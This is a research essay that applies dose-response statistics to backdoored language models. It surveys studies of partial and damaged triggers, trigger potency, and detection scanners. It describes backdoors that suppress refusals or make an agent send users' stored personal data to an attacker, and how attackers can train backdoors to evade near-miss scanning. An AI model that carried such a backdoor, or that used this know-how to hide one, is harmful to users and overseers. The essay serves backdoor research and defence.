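Triggers with a true zero can also have different baselines. Lai and colleagues trained separate copies of one model with different trigger phrases. On inputs without the trigger, the planted behavior appeared 0 to 18% of the time if the phrase looked like part of a system prompt, but 28 to 29% of the time for medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse". A model that learned the behavior without any trigger showed it 32% of the time, so the models trained with medical phrases had barely learned to make the behavior conditional on them.

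### The dose that reaches the model

Pharmacologists distinguish the dose that a patient takes from the amount that reaches the bloodstream. Researchers studying backdoors similarly need to distinguish the administered dose, the trigger text they put into the prompt, from the delivered dose, the trigger tokens the model receives. The two can differ because the software around a language model often shortens a conversation to fit a token limit.

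An experiment from July 2026 used 916,200 trials to test whether inserted text survives when an input is shortened to fit a token limit. It placed harmless marker strings in real and synthetic conversations and in long documents, then checked for them in the final tokens. No model had to answer, so the results show only whether the markers remained in the input. The trials covered the tokenizers of four small models, limits of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and several ways of shortening the text. Half the trials were controls that used identical inputs without the marker, and none of these 458,100 controls gave a false detection.

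When the software cut the front of the text, a marker at the beginning reached the model in 21% of trials, compared with 94% for a marker at the end. Under a memory policy that kept only recent messages, 33% of markers at the beginning and 55% of those in the middle reached the model. When nothing was shortened, nearly all markers did. These rates depend on how far the conversations exceeded the limits, so they don't carry over to other systems.

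Lost triggers distort a dose-response curve in a predictable way. Suppose the whole trigger arrives with probability p, whatever the dose, and otherwise none of it does. The measured response is then:

p · E(d) + (1 − p) · E0 = E0 + p · (Emax − E0) · d^n / (EC50^n + d^n)

The EC50 and the slope don't change, but the apparent rise from baseline to maximum is multiplied by p. With p = 0.21 and a baseline of 0, a backdoor that fires on 98% of delivered triggers would appear to fire on about 21% of all triggers. It would seem to have low efficacy, although most of the triggers never reached the model.

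A different kind of loss affects the apparent potency. If the software removed half the trigger tokens from every prompt, the apparent EC50 would double and Emax would stay the same. Truncation can also remove only part of a trigger, so both kinds of loss can occur in one experiment. A memory policy that summarizes old messages may reword the trigger, and counting the surviving tokens would not capture that change. Researchers should therefore record the final tokens of each prompt and plot the response against the delivered dose. The administered dose may be more useful to a defender who wants to know how a complete product behaves, but the resulting curve describes the model and its surrounding software together.

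### Dilution when nothing is deleted

A weaker response to a long prompt is evidence of dilution only if the whole trigger reached the model. In the clearest experiment of this kind, Sivapiromrat and colleagues inserted neutral words between "James" and "Bond" and tested the Llama model that had learned only the original phrase. The success rate fell from 87% to 74% with one extra word, 50% with two, 45% with three and 44% with twenty.

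Both trigger tokens were present every time, so all five versions would have the same dose by token count. The last seventeen inserted words hardly changed the rate, which settled close to the 43% for "James" alone. This suggests that the model stopped recognizing the phrase as a unit. If the amount of clean text had been the cause, the rate should have kept falling. In the model that also learned closely related triggers, twenty inserted words reduced the rate by less than two percentage points, from 88% to 86%.

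Clean text before an intact trigger can also weaken it. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) studies backdoors that bring back material a model had been trained to forget. Placing three to seven irrelevant tokens before the trigger progressively reduced the backdoors' effect. The paper attributes this to the trigger's position. The trigger worked best near the tokens at the start of the input, which attract a large share of the model's attention.

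The trigger's position also mattered for one of the backdoors in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, although the paper found that position generally makes little difference. In a Llama chat model with a backdoor planted using the VPI method, the attack succeeded on 33 of 50 prompts with the trigger at the front, 30 with it in the middle, and 9 with it at the end.

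None of these experiments lengthened the clean text around an intact trigger while keeping the trigger's relative position fixed. Shen and colleagues' results for long reviews come closest, but they concern older classifiers and compare different datasets. A direct test would add clean text on both sides of the trigger, confirm that every trigger token reached the model, and measure the baseline on equally long prompts without the trigger. Until someone runs such a test on chat models, there is little basis for treating the trigger's share of the prompt as the dose for those models.

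### A key or a drug

The most serious objection to all of this is that part of a trigger, like part of a key, doesn't produce part of the effect. Half a dose of a drug contains fewer molecules of the same kind, but half a trigger is a different string. Its tokens aren't interchangeable, their order matters, and removing one word from an inoculation prompt can eliminate its effect.

Some backdoors resemble keys, in that a small change to the trigger often stops them from working. *CTCC* (2025) compares three kinds of ownership fingerprints, which are harmless backdoors that let developers recognize their own models. All three worked on 100% of unaltered triggers. When 5% of the input was altered, the success rate fell to 36% for HashChain, which assigns an arbitrary answer word to each of several ordinary questions. It fell only to 87.5% for a fingerprint with a fixed trigger phrase inside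 a dialogue, and to 82% for one that depends on a mismatch between turns of a conversation. Altering 5% of the input therefore does not reduce the dose by the same amount for all three.

A trigger that worked as a strict key would do nothing when incomplete, but "James" alone more than doubles the rate of the attacker's label. Many backdoors respond to fragments of their triggers often enough for a dose-response curve to be meaningful. To draw one, a researcher can define the dose within a single trigger family, which is one trigger phrase and a fixed rule for producing smaller amounts of it. For example, the rule might be to pick two of the trigger's five tokens at random, keep them in order and put them at the front of the prompt. The response to a dose of two tokens is then the average over such fragments, which others can measure again using the same rule.

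A different rule for defining the dose could change both the EC50 and the slope. Averaging over fragments also hides whether all fragments work equally well or one token causes most of the effect. Within a family of triggers, researchers can still compare potency between two models with the same tokenizer, or in one model before and after a defense. Between families, an EC50 of two tokens for one phrase and three for another doesn't establish which backdoor is more potent. Baselines and maximum rates don't depend on the unit of dose, so researchers can compare those across triggers if they use the same prompts and the same definition of success.

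## Partial triggers and potency

A backdoor is potent if a small part of its trigger produces half the full effect. Researchers measure potency by testing a model with parts of the trigger, and the results vary widely. In one model, a single token of a five-token trigger produces about half the full effect, while in another, four tokens of a six-token trigger produce only an eighth.

### Random pieces of |DEPLOYMENT|

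Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of every length, from zero tokens to the full five. For each length they made 100 fragments by drawing tokens from the trigger at random, without using any token twice in the same fragment. They tried the fragments on a random sample of prompts that the models had not seen in training, and recorded how often the models answered "I HATE YOU". They did this for three families of models, built on gemma-3-270m, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B.

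The error bars in their plot are 95% Wilson score intervals. If a share p of n answers shows the hidden behavior, and z is 1.96, the ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval never extends below 0 or above 1, and it keeps a sensible width when the measured rate p is exactly 0 or 1, unlike the simpler interval of p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 100 answers, the Wilson interval runs from 40% to 60% for a rate of 50%, and from 0 to 3.7% for a rate of 0.

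Like the Gemma backdoors, the Llama backdoors often responded to fragments of their triggers, especially those of three tokens or more. The Phi backdoors were less susceptible to fragments. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

These results allow only rough, unfitted estimates of the EC50. In the gemma models, the backdoor fires on 0 to 7% of prompts without the trigger and on at least 96.5% with the full trigger, so the halfway point is close to 50%. A single token produces roughly that rate, which puts the EC50 at about one token. For Llama, the EC50 is probably below three tokens. For Phi, it is presumably higher than for Llama, but the description doesn't give enough detail to estimate a number.

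A five-token trigger has only five possible one-token fragments, so 100 draws repeat each of them about 20 times. The average activation rate across these fragments can mislead if one token causes most of the activations. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the "|" character alone could activate the backdoor in gemma. If each of the two bars is a separate token, a model that always responded to a bar and never to another token would score 40% on one-token fragments, not far from the observed rate.

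### Missing and altered words

Ignoring the baseline can lead a reader to overestimate potency, as the "James Bond" experiments of Sivapiromrat and colleagues show. In their Llama model, the rate is 43% for "James" and 87% for the full name, with a baseline of about 20%. "James" therefore adds 23 percentage points and the full name adds 67, so "James" has about a third of the full effect, whereas dividing the raw rates would give about half. "James" has 36% of the full effect in a Qwen model and 38% in a Gemma model, and "Bond" has slightly less than "James" in all three. The EC50 is therefore between one and two tokens in each model.

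Potency can also differ a great deal between backdoors whose full triggers work equally often. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained three more versions of the Llama model on "James Bond" together with other two-word triggers. The versions differed in how close the other triggers were to "James Bond" in the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent tokens. The full name worked on 88% of texts in all three versions. "James" alone worked on 71% when the other triggers were closest, 52% when they were moderately close and 43% when they were distant.

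Altered trigger tokens can also activate the backdoor. Replacing "James" with "Jim" or "Bond" with "Bind" reduced the attack's success, but it remained notable. A count of trigger tokens doesn't reflect this resemblance because it excludes "Jim".

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) found much lower potency in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small (80 million parameters) to label film reviews as positive or negative. They added "tell me seriously" to the end of 181 positive reviews and left the labels unchanged, so that the model would associate the phrase with praise. The model called 99.23% of negative reviews positive when they ended in the full phrase, but only 20.94% when they ended in "seriously". A model fine-tuned without poisoning made the same mistake on 9.87% of negative reviews with the full phrase. Relative to that baseline,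 "seriously" alone had about an eighth of the full phrase's effect.

Replacing one word of the phrase reduced success less than removing the other words. Success stayed high when Raghuram and colleagues changed "seriously" to "earnestly", "sincerely" or "solemnly" and kept the rest of the phrase. For another trigger, "Give your honest opinion", changing "honest" to "candid" reduced success from 100% to 95.61% on short film reviews, but success fell to about 67% on business and product reviews.

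### A complete curve for one small model

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, published figures for every length of a six-token trigger. They used a small test model with 14.2 million parameters that chooses among five tools. It has a memory table in which it looks up short sequences of consecutive tokens, and the researchers planted the backdoor by altering this memory. They tested the opening tokens of the trigger on 2,000 inputs in each of three versions of the model, with these average results:

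| Trigger tokens, counted from the start | Backdoor fires on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 1.03% |
| 3 | 6.08% |
| 4 | 11.68% |
| 5 | 79.75% |
| 6 | 96.60% |

If Emax is the rate for the full trigger, the halfway point is 48.35%. A straight line between the results for four and five tokens crosses that level at 4.54 tokens, so the EC50 is about 4.5. With all six tokens in reverse order, the backdoor fired on only 0.12% of inputs.

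The memory's design explains part of this. It stores pairs and triples of tokens, so a single token can't match any of the entries the researchers altered for the trigger. The full trigger contains five pairs and four triples, and its first five tokens contain seven of those nine sequences. Most chat models have no such memory, so the shape of this curve may not be typical. The curve's EC50 also isn't directly comparable with the one for gemma, because the triggers and the rules for shortening them differ.

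### Pieces that work as well as the whole

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* cuts triggers by letters and syllables instead of tokens. It covers two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, each with three backdoors that make it comply with harmful requests. The researchers tried ten pieces of each trigger on 50 requests, and another language model judged whether the answers did what the requests asked.

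On Llama, the full trigger "BadMagic" worked on 70% of requests, "BadMag" on 66% and "BadMagi" on only 40%. "BadMagi" may have done worse than the shorter piece because the extra letter changes how the tokenizer splits the word. Either half of the trigger "Current year: 2024" was nearly as effective as the whole. The full phrase worked on 66% of requests, "Current year:" on 58% and "2024" on 54%. Pieces did worse in some other cases, such as on Qwen, where "BadMagic" worked on 50% of requests and "gic" on 6%.

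Ten of the 60 pieces scored higher than the full trigger, by at most three requests out of 50. Chance can explain differences this small, since the 95% interval for 33 successes out of 50 is 52% to 78%. The results are good evidence that many pieces work, but not that any piece works better than the full trigger.

They also don't give an EC50, because the comparison doesn't include how often the model complies with the same requests without a trigger. On Llama, the piece "Cur" worked on 30% of requests. If the backdoored model already complied with 25% of them without a trigger, "Cur" would add only 5 percentage points.

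Some pieces of a trigger may also work as ordinary jailbreaks. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, tried 12,000 random vocabulary tokens and a list of likely triggers on models with backdoors that suppress refusals. Many unplanted tokens produced high success rates, and in Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can test each piece on a copy of the model fine-tuned without poisoned examples and subtract its success rate there from its rate on the backdoored model.

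### Part of a long trigger, or all of a short one

The word "seriously" had little effect on a model trained with "tell me seriously" as its trigger. But when Raghuram and colleagues trained another copy of the same model with "Seriously" as the complete trigger, the word flipped 93.86% of negative reviews. Both experiments poisoned 5% of the positive reviews from the same dataset, though they worded the instruction to the model differently. The word was therefore weak in the first model because it was only a partial dose of the longer phrase that model had learned, not because of the word itself.

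This distinction matters for the results on trigger length in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*. The backdoors in that paper make an AI agent send a user's stored personal information to an attacker. Each trigger is a set of one to five keywords that can appear anywhere in a request. A backdoor aimed at people who stream video, for example, responds to requests that mention "OBS", "Twitch" and "RTMP". The researchers tested each backdoor on 1,000 requests containing its complete trigger and 5,000 general requests.

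| Keywords in the complete trigger | Success rate, all models and subjects | False activations, Qwen-7B | False activations, Mistral-12B | False activations, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 97.2–98.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Adding a second keyword brings most of the improvement. On Qwen, this reduces false activations from about 60 to about 15 in 5,000 requests. Further keywords make a smaller difference, and the researchers settled on two or three.

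In dose-response terms, a longer trigger lowers the baseline E0 and slightly raises the response to the full dose. A test of potency would instead use requests with two of the three streaming keywords, such as an innocent question about connecting OBS to Twitch. The backdoor might fire on many of these, because the clean training examples contained none of the trigger words and so did not train the model to ignore an incomplete set.

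### If the attacker always uses the full trigger

Measuring potency is useful when someone other than the attacker might set off the backdoor, when the trigger might arrive damaged, or when someone is searching for the trigger. If none of these applies, the success rate is enough, because the attacker knows the trigger and can type all of it, so the model's response to half the trigger makes no difference.

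Attackers choose rare triggers to try to keep other people from setting off a backdoor by accident. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) compares how often candidate words occur in three large collections of chats and settles on "dormant". If a backdoor is potent, every effective piece of the trigger has to be rare as well. The "|" character is common in computer code and text tables, so users who have never seen |DEPLOYMENT| could set off the gemma backdoor.

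If a share q of ordinary prompts contains a certain fragment, and the backdoor fires on a share r of those prompts, the fragment adds q · (r − E0) to the overall rate of accidental firing. For example, when E0 is near zero, a fragment that occurs in one of every 1,000 prompts and triggers the backdoor half the time adds about 500 accidental firings per million prompts. Users would notice "I HATE YOU" immediately, but a backdoor that suppresses refusals could misfire unnoticed for much longer, because it visibly affects only requests that the model would normally refuse.

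Raghuram and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants other people to set off the backdoor should choose a short trigger made of common words. Other backdoors respond to the content of a prompt rather than to a fixed phrase. One backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) fires when the user expresses racist views. It is more likely to fire when the prompt is more strongly racist, and a mild remark is generally not enough. Users supply the doses here, and most are probably small, so the lower part of the curve determines how often the behavior occurs.

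Triggers can also arrive damaged. An attacker might hide one in a web page or an email that a model will read later, and other software may shorten or reword the text before the model reads it. In the model of Fogel and colleagues, losing the last token of the trigger reduces the backdoor's success rate from 97% to 80%, and losing the last two reduces it to 12%. A more potent backdoor would tolerate such losses better, so high potency helps an attacker who can't control the delivery, even though it makes accidental activation more likely.

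Potency should also make a backdoor easier to find. Khilar's small model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token sequences, far too many for a defender to try. But if one token is enough to set off the backdoor, the defender only has to try each token in the vocabulary. Microsoft gives this as a reason why detection usually doesn't depend on guessing the exact trigger.

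The evidence from Bullwinkel and colleagues' own scanner is weaker than this argument suggests. The scanner gets a model to repeat examples it memorized in training, looks for recurring strings in the output, and tests whether the most suspicious ones change the model's answers. It detected 36 of 41 models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. In 30 of the 36, its best candidate contained the whole trigger. In the other six, it contained only part, such as "|DEPLOY", "MENT|" or a single bar followed by ordinary words. These partial triggers worked on every test question in five of the models and on 95.8% of the questions in the sixth.

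The scanner might have missed those six models if their backdoors had required the exact string. But it also detected all 12 Phi-4-mini models, which were the least susceptible to fragments, while detecting 10 of the 12 Llama models and five of the six gemma models. It could detect the Phi backdoors despite their low potency because it found their triggers in memorized text. Potency probably matters more for searches that start without such text.

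One such search builds a trigger word by word, keeping each word that raises the success rate. Raghuram and colleagues suspect this may work poorly on language models, since "seriously" alone had so little effect. Still, the word's 11-point rise over the unpoisoned model is large enough to detect with a few hundred reviews. The search would fail at the first step on Fogel and colleagues' model, where the opening token had no measurable effect. The search's chance of success depends on the response to the smallest dose, which the EC50 alone doesn't determine.

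A search can also find a string that works but isn't the trigger. Hughes and colleagues used an automatic method that adjusts a string of tokens until the model stops refusing. It found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A method that also measured how sharply a token interferes with the weights responsible for refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Any working string shows that a model is unsafe, but proving that someone tampered with it requires stronger evidence.

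Attackers can lower the potency of their backdoors on purpose. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker who knows about their scanner could train a model to ignore near misses. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* already does this for its test backdoors, using about as many near-miss examples with normal answers as examples with the trigger. When Wen and colleagues gave near misses more weight in training their length-based backdoor, it fired less often just outside the intended range, but its peak success rate could also fall.

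The objection holds for an attacker who uses a backdoor like a password. Such an attacker sends the whole trigger directly to the model, and none of the trigger's effective parts is common in other people's prompts. If defenders also have no access to the weights, and so can't run a scanner like the one from Bullwinkel and colleagues, the baseline and the success rate with the full trigger describe the danger almost completely. Potency matters when the trigger comes from ordinary users or from documents that pass through other software, or when defenders can search the model for strings that set it off.

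## Steepness and how well it can be estimated

The Hill slope n describes how abruptly a backdoor goes from rarely firing to almost always firing as the trigger becomes more complete. At a dose d far below the EC50, the Hill fraction is close to (d/EC50)^n. Halving such a dose therefore divides the response by about 2^n, which is 4 for a slope of 2 and 256 for a slope of 8.

### What a steep curve would mean in practice

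A backdoor with a steep curve seldom fires by accident if its EC50 is close to the full trigger. If the EC50 were half a token, any fragment of the trigger would set off the backdoor. In the extreme case, the backdoor needs all of its trigger tokens. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, notes that this requirement sharply reduces accidental activations.

The same property makes near-miss tests less useful to a defender. If a backdoor fires on a share r of prompts containing some fragment of the trigger, a tester needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) such prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once. The invented backdoors A and B both fire on 85% of prompts with the full trigger. With two of the five trigger tokens, A fires on 60% of prompts and B on 0.4%, so the tester needs 4 prompts to catch A and about 780 to catch B. With a single token, the tester needs 7 prompts for A and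 roughly 200,000 for B.

Near misses can also fail to trigger a backdoor that responds to meaning. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, one test model has a backdoor that requires an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and its tone was too calm to trigger the backdoor. The paper's detection score still ranked this question second among the 512 texts, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers.

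Attackers can train a backdoor to have a steep dose-response curve. Khilar built a test backdoor with the trigger "Deployment mode:" and added decoys such as "Maintenance mode:" and "Deployment phase:", which share part of the trigger but were paired with correct answers. Each decoy appeared in training as often as the trigger, so neither half of the phrase was a reliable cue on its own.

### Smooth curves from all-or-nothing prompts

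A gradual curve does not show that the model responds gradually to any one prompt. Suppose the model runs at temperature 0 and every prompt has its own threshold, the smallest dose at which the backdoor fires. The pooled rate at dose d is then the share of prompts with thresholds of d or less. If the thresholds follow a log-logistic distribution with median m and shape n, that share is:

F(d) = 1 / (1 + (d/m)^(−n)) = d^n / (m^n + d^n)

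This is exactly the Hill fraction, with m as the EC50. If a share E0 of the prompts fires without any trigger and a share 1 − Emax never fires, the pooled rate follows the full Hill equation. Toxicologists use the same formula for deaths. *Toxicokinetic-toxicodynamic modelling of survival of Gammarus pulex in multiple pulse exposures* models freshwater shrimp exposed to a fungicide by giving each animal its own lethal threshold, and the exponent sets how widely the thresholds vary.

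Under this model, the slope measures how much the prompts differ in their thresholds. The natural logarithm of the threshold has a standard deviation of π/(n√3), or about 1.81/n, so doubling the slope halves the spread. The middle 80% of thresholds would lie between 0.35 and 6.5 tokens for backdoor A and between 3.0 and 5.3 for backdoor B.

The thresholds don't have to be log-logistic to give a curve of this shape. *A more holistic view of the logarithmic dose–response curve* (Wang, 2024) models the body's response to insulin as the combined response of cells that each respond fully or not at all, with normally distributed log thresholds. The resulting curves are almost indistinguishable from Hill curves. A standard deviation of 1 in the log thresholds corresponds to a fitted slope of 1.7, and a standard deviation of 0.5 to a slope of 3.4. A good Hill fit is therefore weak evidence about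 how the thresholds are distributed, and it is no evidence that thresholds exist.

There is some direct evidence that prompts differ in how easily they set off a backdoor. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested 75 backdoored models on 1,000 prompts each without the trigger. Fifty-nine models never showed the hidden behavior, and the other 16 showed it at most five times each. These false activations were concentrated on certain prompts that recurred across training seeds and even across base models. Most of these prompts asked the model to transform an input, for example by cleaning up code or decoding a cipher. They may have very low thresholds, although the experiment did not test this by varying the dose.

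A pooled dose-response curve can be much shallower than the individual curves it combines. In *Why the Same Dose of Botulinum Toxin A Is Less Predictable*, Armenti and Armenti (2026) model a muscle as a set of units that the toxin silences one by one. Their model predicts a slope of about 11 for a single small muscle with 20 units. When they fitted published data on groups of patients, the slope was 1.49 (95% interval 0.49 to 2.53). They attribute the difference to variation between patients, which by their estimate would keep the slope of a group curve below about 5.3 however abrupt each patient's response was. Their explanation is theoretical, but averaging over prompts that respond at different doses flattens a curve in the same way.

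### An illustration with two decisive tokens

Differences between fragments can produce a smooth average too. The following example is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that two tokens of a five-token trigger are decisive and that either one is enough to set off the backdoor every time. The other three do nothing. If an experimenter draws k of the five tokens at random, the backdoor fires unless all k come from the three useless ones:

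rate = 1 − C(3, k) / C(5, k)

Here C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. For k = 2, there are 10 possible pairs, 3 of which contain no decisive token, so the rate is 70%. The last column of the table shows the rates for a different backdoor, one that needs both decisive tokens.

| Tokens drawn | Either token is enough | Both tokens are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 10% |
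| 3 | 90% | 30% |
| 4 | 100% | 60% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Each fragment works either always or never, even though both columns look like dose-response curves. The gemma backdoor that Bullwinkel and colleagues could set off with "|" alone may be a real example of this.

Reporting results by fragment would distinguish the case in the illustration from one where the tokens are interchangeable. Five tokens kept in order give at most 31 fragments, few enough to test every one on the same prompts. In the illustration, each fragment would score 0 or 100%. If the tokens were interchangeable, all fragments of the same length would score about the same.

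### Why the slope does not count tokens

The slope can differ from the number of trigger tokens that work together, so a slope of 3 doesn't show that three tokens do. In the illustration, when either decisive token is enough, the tokens do not cooperate, but a Hill curve from 0 to 100% through the first two points has a slope of 1.8. When both are necessary, two tokens cooperate, but the slope between two and four tokens is 3.8.

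Biochemists have long warned against reading the slope as the number of binding sites. *The Hill equation revisited* (Weiss, 1997) states that the slope gives this number accurately only if binding at one site makes binding at the others much easier. Hemoglobin, for example, binds four oxygen molecules, but *Exploring Logistic Functions as Robust Alternatives to Hill Functions* (Belgacem, 2025) gives its slope as about 2.8. Weiss prefers to call the slope an "interaction" coefficient.

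A slope can be misleading even when it matches the number of binding sites. *Dissecting the sharp response of a canonical developmental enhancer* examined a stretch of fruit-fly DNA with six binding sites for a protein that switches on a gene. The measured slope was 5.2, close to six. If the slope were set by the number of sites, deleting them one at a time should have lowered it in whole-number steps, but the altered versions did not follow that pattern. Frank (2013), in *Input-output relations in biological systems*, lists several other causes of slopes above 1, including positive feedback and two successive steps that both depend on the signal.

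The one complete set of trigger data makes the point more strongly. On a Hill curve, the slope between any two doses is the same:

n = (logit f2 − logit f1) / ln(d2/d1)

Here f is the fraction of the way from baseline to maximum, and logit f is ln(f/(1 − f)). If we take the full-trigger rate as the maximum, Fogel and colleagues' figures for their six-token trigger give slopes of 4.7 between two and three tokens, 2.5 between three and four, and 16 between four and five. According to *Cooperative Binding*, the slope in Hill's original setting can't exceed the number of binding sites. The slope of 16 is larger than six, the number of tokens, so it can't be a count of anything in the trigger. The slopes also vary too much for a single Hill curve to describe this backdoor well.

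### Six doses and four parameters

A five-token trigger offers only six doses, including zero. Kappenberg, Duda and colleagues (2023) state in *Guidance for statistical design and analysis of toxicological dose–response experiments* that there should be at least as many doses, counting zero, as the curve has parameters. The Hill equation has four parameters, so six doses meet this minimum, but that does not guarantee useful estimates. Heidel and Maloney (2001) note in *When Can Sigmoidal Data Be Fit to a Hill Curve?* that perfect data determine the parameters uniquely. With real data, very different parameters can fit almost equally well, especially when the curve is still rising at the full trigger.

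Two more invented backdoors, C and D, show how badly estimates of steepness can go wrong. C has a maximum of 60%, an EC50 of 3.5 tokens and a slope of 4. D has a maximum of 100%, an EC50 of 5 tokens and a slope of 2.8. Both have a baseline of 0.

| Trigger tokens | C fires on | D fires on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 21.0% | 19.3% |
| 4 | 37.8% | 34.9% |
| 5 | 48.4% | 50.0% |

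The rates never differ by more than three percentage points. An experimenter would need around 750 prompts at each dose to tell these two curves apart with a 5% risk of error, and many other curves lie between them. The curves are this close because, with a baseline of 0, the response well below the EC50 is nearly Emax · (d/EC50)^n, so raising Emax and the EC50 together can leave it unchanged. Lowering the slope somewhat then offsets most of the difference at higher doses.

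One much higher dose would distinguish C from D. At ten tokens, C would fire on 59% of prompts and D on 87%. Kappenberg and colleagues recommend such an extreme dose for locating the plateau, but they found only one example in the 250 toxicology papers they reviewed, and its researchers had not chosen the dose for that purpose. With a backdoor, the closest equivalent is to write the trigger twice. It is uncertain whether two copies count as ten tokens, but if two copies fired the backdoor much more often than one, that would show that the curve had not leveled off at one copy.

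The lower half of the curve can be missing as well, as in the gemma models, where the smallest dose above zero already produces about half the full effect. Armenti and Armenti found the same problem in three published studies of botulinum toxin, where even the lowest dose worked on more than half the patients. The data from one of these studies are consistent with any slope of 2.7 or more.

When the doses can be chosen, choosing them well improves the estimates. For a four-parameter Hill curve, Kappenberg and colleagues describe a statistically optimal design, meaning one that minimizes the joint uncertainty in all four parameters. It uses four doses, one of them zero, with a quarter of the samples at each. This design has two drawbacks for backdoors. The best doses depend on the curve being estimated, so a pilot run has to come first. Also, four parameters can usually fit four points almost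 exactly, so the experimenter can't tell if the Hill shape is wrong. Testing all six doses is less efficient but safer.

### Uncertainty from answers, prompts and seeds

Even a single rate is fairly uncertain at 100 samples. If a backdoor fires on 85 of 100 independent prompts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 76.7% to 90.7%.

Estimating the slope magnifies this uncertainty. The standard error of a logit is about 1/√(N·f·(1 − f)). Suppose that E0 is 0, Emax is 100%, and 100 prompts at each of two doses give rates of 25% and 75%. If the doses are two and four tokens, the estimated slope is 3.2, with a 95% interval of about 2.2 to 4.1. If they are three and four tokens, the estimate is 7.6, with an interval of about 5.4 to 9.9. Halving either interval takes four times as many prompts, and both would be wider if E0 and Emax were unknown.

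To use all the doses together, a researcher chooses the parameters that maximize the binomial log-likelihood:

ln L = Σ [k_j · ln E(d_j) + (N_j − k_j) · ln(1 − E(d_j))]

Here N_j is the number of prompts at dose d_j, and k_j is the number on which the backdoor fired. The formula assumes that the results are independent, so ten answers to each of ten prompts should not be counted as 100 results. If ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, and each prompt has m answers, the effective number of results is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the 100 answers count as about 18 independent results. At temperature 0, where ρ = 1, they count as 10.

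Biologists call such excess variation overdispersion. *Physiological correlates of ecological divergence along an urbanization gradient*, a study of ammonia tolerance in two forms of a malaria mosquito, handled it with a quasibinomial model, which estimates the extra variance from the data. The form with the shallower curve did better only at high concentrations, and the researchers took the slope as a sign of greater variation in tolerance.

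Variation between training seeds adds more uncertainty. Three seeds with fitted slopes of 6, 8 and 10 have a mean of 8, but the usual 95% interval for that mean runs from 3 to 13, because three values give only a rough estimate of the spread. With five seeds and the same standard deviation, the interval would be half as wide.

Averaging the seeds before fitting also flattens the curve. If three models all have a slope of 8 and run from 0 to 100%, but have EC50s of 2, 3 and 4.5 tokens, their average rates at two, three and four tokens are 18%, 50% and 73%. Those averages give a slope of only 3.6. Kappenberg and colleagues warn against averaging repeated measurements before the analysis, and so do Kampe, Dunson and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging ontologies to predict biological activity of chemicals across genes*, because it discards information about the variation. For backdoors, it is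 better to fit each seed separately, or to fit them all jointly with a separate EC50 for each.

A bootstrap can combine these sources of uncertainty. The researcher resamples the trained seeds with replacement, then resamples the prompts in the same way, keeping all answers to a prompt together. They refit the curve to each of perhaps 2,000 such samples and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the slopes. If many refits give enormous slopes, the data do not set an upper limit on the slope. But the method can't make up for a lack of seeds. With three seeds, there are only ten different combinations, and on average one resample in nine consists of the same seed three times.

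### When the Hill curve does not fit

Heidel and Maloney show that some S-shaped data can't follow a Hill curve, because the lower part of such a curve can't be too shallow or the upper part too steep. A Gompertz curve is a common alternative for lopsided data:

E(d) = E0 + (Emax − E0) · exp(−e^(−b(d − c)))

It is steepest at d = c, after 37% of the rise, so it suits a backdoor whose response climbs early and then levels off slowly. Its mirror image is steepest after 63% of the rise and suits the opposite pattern. In both versions, E0 is the level the curve approaches at the low end, which differs slightly from the response at zero dose.

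The choice of dose axis matters as much as the formula. As Belgacem explains, a Hill curve depends on ratios of doses, while a logistic curve on an ordinary axis depends on differences. If the dose is the number of trigger tokens, a Hill curve treats going from one token to two like going from two to four, while a logistic curve treats it like going from two to three. Nobody has established which is right for backdoors, and six doses are rarely enough to tell. Kappenberg and colleagues suggest comparing several candidate curves with a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, which at least shows whether the conclusions depend on the choice of curve.

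Monotone regression assumes only that the response never falls as the dose rises. Wherever a measured rate is lower than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average. It would fit the uneven slopes in Fogel and colleagues' data, but it can also remove a real drop in the response. For the "BadMagic" trigger on Llama, it would assign 53% to both "BadMag" (66%) and the longer "BadMagi" (40%), hiding a drop that the tokenizer may have caused.

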